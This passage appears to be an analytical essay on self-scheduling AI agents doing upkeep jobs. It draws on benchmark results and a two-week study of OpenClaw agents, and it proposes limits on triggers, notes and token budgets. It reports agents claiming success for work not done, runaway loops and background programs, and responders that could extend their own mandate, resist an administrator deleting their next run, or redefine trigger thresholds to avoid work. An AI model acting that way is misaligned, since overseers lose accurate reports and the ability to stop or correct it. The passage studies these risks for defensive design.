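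The same model with the same tools could do very well in one run and badly in the next. Jin and colleagues broke down the variation in scores among the five best models on each task, and differences between repeated runs accounted for the largest share on all eight tasks. On the hourly price check, the typical spread between runs was 27.5 points with the sleep tool, 17.5 with watcher programs and 4.7 with scheduled jobs. Three to six runs per combination are too few to rank individual models reliably, but the results are good reason not to trust one successful trial of a self-scheduling agent.

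Letting an agent rewrite its own rules after seeing the results had mixed effects. In one experiment on the price-jump task, a coding agent revised the program around GPT-5.6 luna every three days. The score rose from 11.2 to 13.3 when the more capable GPT-5.6 sol made the revisions, although scores varied widely between runs. When luna made them itself, the score fell to 7.3. Luna had replaced judgement with rigid rules. The agent could issue a warning only if a headline contained one of 45 listed words, and there were 47 exceptions copied from past headlines. The new trigger condition fitted the few events luna had already seen but missed later ones.

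A simple outside check did better on the popularity task. Jin and colleagues started three agents at once, accepted output only from the one that had done best so far, and shut down the weaker ones. This raised the average score for every combination they tried, at about 1.6 times the cost. The check helped because results came in within hours, so the system could recognise a bad interval early. Many upkeep jobs, such as watching for intruders, don't provide such feedback, because an intruder nobody notices doesn't lower any score.

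### Jobs that didn't fire and loops that didn't stop

ReLiveGym's simulated clock always woke the agent on time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found real schedulers less dependable. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted access to their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

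Both the heartbeats and the scheduled jobs had bugs, and jobs often failed to fire. Some agents had no working scheduler for the first few days. When nothing happened, people noticed and restarted the job or sent a message such as "check email". An upgrade on 10 February, during the study, fixed part of the problem. Much of the upkeep that looked independent therefore still relied on people watching.

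Shapira and colleagues had expected the agents to use self-scheduling more. An agent could have written a list of steps into its heartbeat checklist and worked through them over several days. The agents rarely did this, even when told to act independently, and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead. This didn't change after the upgrade, so broken schedulers weren't the only reason. The result is some evidence that an agent able to schedule itself won't necessarily start long projects. But the study covers two models from early 2026, and AI agents have improved a great deal since.

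The study also found the opposite problem, with agents getting caught in loops and using resources without control. Such a loop doesn't need a scheduler. If two agents in a shared chat each reply to every message from the other, each reply triggers the next. An agent with unrestricted access to its machine can also start a background program that runs until someone stops it. Removing the scheduling tool would prevent neither, so a list of scheduled jobs may omit some of the activity that runs indefinitely.

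Newer schedulers make missed jobs easier to notice. Hermes Agent labels a job as overdue when it is more than 15 minutes past its start time. OpenClaw waits for the user to agree to a job and then creates it already switched on, because its scheduler reports repeated errors only for switched-on jobs. A job left switched off while it waits for approval could be forgotten without producing an error. These checks help with schedules that don't fire, but they wouldn't have caught Haiku's three-week sleep, since no job was overdue.

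### Can bounded services act as one agent?

Drexler anticipated the worry that many services might together behave like the lasting agent they were meant to replace. In Section 6 of his 2019 report, he argues that a system of AI services is not equivalent to an agent that maximises a single utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising such a function. But their theorem covers one agent, and a system made of consistent parts may not be consistent as a whole.

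To see why, suppose three services vote by ranking the options A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each ranking is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent those preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

In 2019, after discussing the report with Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarised another part of its argument, that the members of such a system can compete and criticise each other's work, which makes the system quite unlike a single agent. Ngo nevertheless doubted many of Drexler's conclusions.

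These arguments are strongest when the services have different aims, but the responders that guard a network usually share the same ones. They tend to be the same model with the same instructions, and each starts with its predecessor's notes, so they have no disagreement that would prevent them from acting together. The theorem's limits show that a group doesn't have to act like one agent, but they don't rule it out.

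Drexler warned in section 14.8 that connected services could develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and called for more research on how to avoid such behaviour. A responder that schedules itself can extend its own mandate. Drexler's 2026 comparison with human institutions suggests part of an answer, because units in those institutions don't normally set their own budgets or scopes.

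For upkeep, the question can be made more precise. Let N(k) be the notes available to run k, and let O(k) be what it observes. The run produces an action A(k), new notes N(k+1) and a time for the next run, t(k+1):

(A(k), N(k+1), t(k+1)) = f(N(k), O(k))

Here f is the model with its instructions. If the model can write anything in the notes and choose any time for its next run, the formula also describes one agent with a memory. The notes carry its plans, and the times determine when it acts. Shutting down the model between runs doesn't change the formula.

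An agent that never restarts may not remember much more than a series of separate responders. In ReLiveGym, the standard agents kept only their original instructions and a limited amount of recent text. Separate responders with good notes could remember more than such an agent.

The argument about self-preservation then applies to the chain of runs. If a responder is told to keep intruders out indefinitely and can set triggers, scheduling another run serves that goal, and an administrator who deletes the scheduled run interferes with that goal.

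### Conditions for a real split

The formula shows where designers can limit the system. They can control when the next run happens, what the notes contain and how many runs there are in total, and they can keep the responder from changing the condition it responds to.

**Who may write triggers** matters most directly. A responder can safely propose a start time if a separate rule enforces a minimum and maximum wait. The minimum prevents constant activity, and the maximum prevents a three-week gap between runs. Letting a run delete its own trigger is riskier, because a mistaken claim that the job is finished would end the upkeep. In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents sometimes reported success when the work hadn't been done. When upkeep must continue, a run should therefore be able to request that its trigger be deleted, but not delete it itself.

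Restricting the scheduler isn't enough. The responder also shouldn't be able to start background programs that outlast it or produce events that trigger its next run. Events that a responder causes could carry a label that makes the watcher ignore them, unless the owner has approved them as triggers.

Even when a person writes the trigger, an agent can last across runs if its memory is unrestricted. OpenClaw's half-hourly check runs in an ongoing conversation, so each time the agent can continue whatever it was doing. The owner can still easily stop it, but the runs are no longer independent tasks. A responder that keeps no notes but can write new jobs can put its plans in the next job's instructions, so permission to write triggers often includes a form of memory.

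Designers can limit the notes to facts that the next task needs. A disk responder could record how full the disk was, what it deleted and whether the deletion worked, in fixed fields that leave no place for a plan. A person or another system could check these entries against the disk. Free-form notes are more useful for unfamiliar problems, but they are harder to check and can carry mistakes or an intruder's hidden instructions into every later run.

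The total number of runs needs a cap, as well as the rate. Limiting the number of generations doesn't work well by itself, because if each run books two successors, ten generations allow 1,023 runs. A shared budget is stricter. Suppose an owner gives a task and all its successors 1 million tokens to share, and a run that books several successors has to divide what is left among them. If each run uses at least 25,000 tokens, there can be at most 40 runs, whether they follow one another or branch.

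Permanent upkeep will eventually need a new budget, and someone outside the chain has to grant it. If a script grants 1 million tokens every month without checking anything, the total cap becomes a monthly rate cap, much as automatic renewal defeats the purpose of a lease. Whoever grants the budget should look at what the tasks achieved with the last one. For a harmless job that uses few tokens, such as deleting temporary files, a yearly review may be enough.

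It also matters who chooses the trigger condition. A responder that can redefine "too full" from 85% to 99% can avoid work it should do, and one that can lower the threshold to 20% can trigger itself every hour without need. It may also set a bad condition by mistake, as GPT-5.6 luna did when it wrote rules that were too narrow. A model can draft a good condition, but someone else should approve it, test it on cases the model didn't see while drafting, and keep the approved version where the responder can't edit it.

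Certificate renewal can easily meet all these conditions. The responder reports the new expiry date, and a fixed rule checks it against the certificate, then schedules the next renewal for 30 days before that date. Disk upkeep can meet them too, with fixed limits and short records. On a network, the memory condition conflicts with the job, because recognising a slow intrusion requires a record of earlier suspicions. Designers can still keep the triggers, the budget and the approved condition out of the responders' control.
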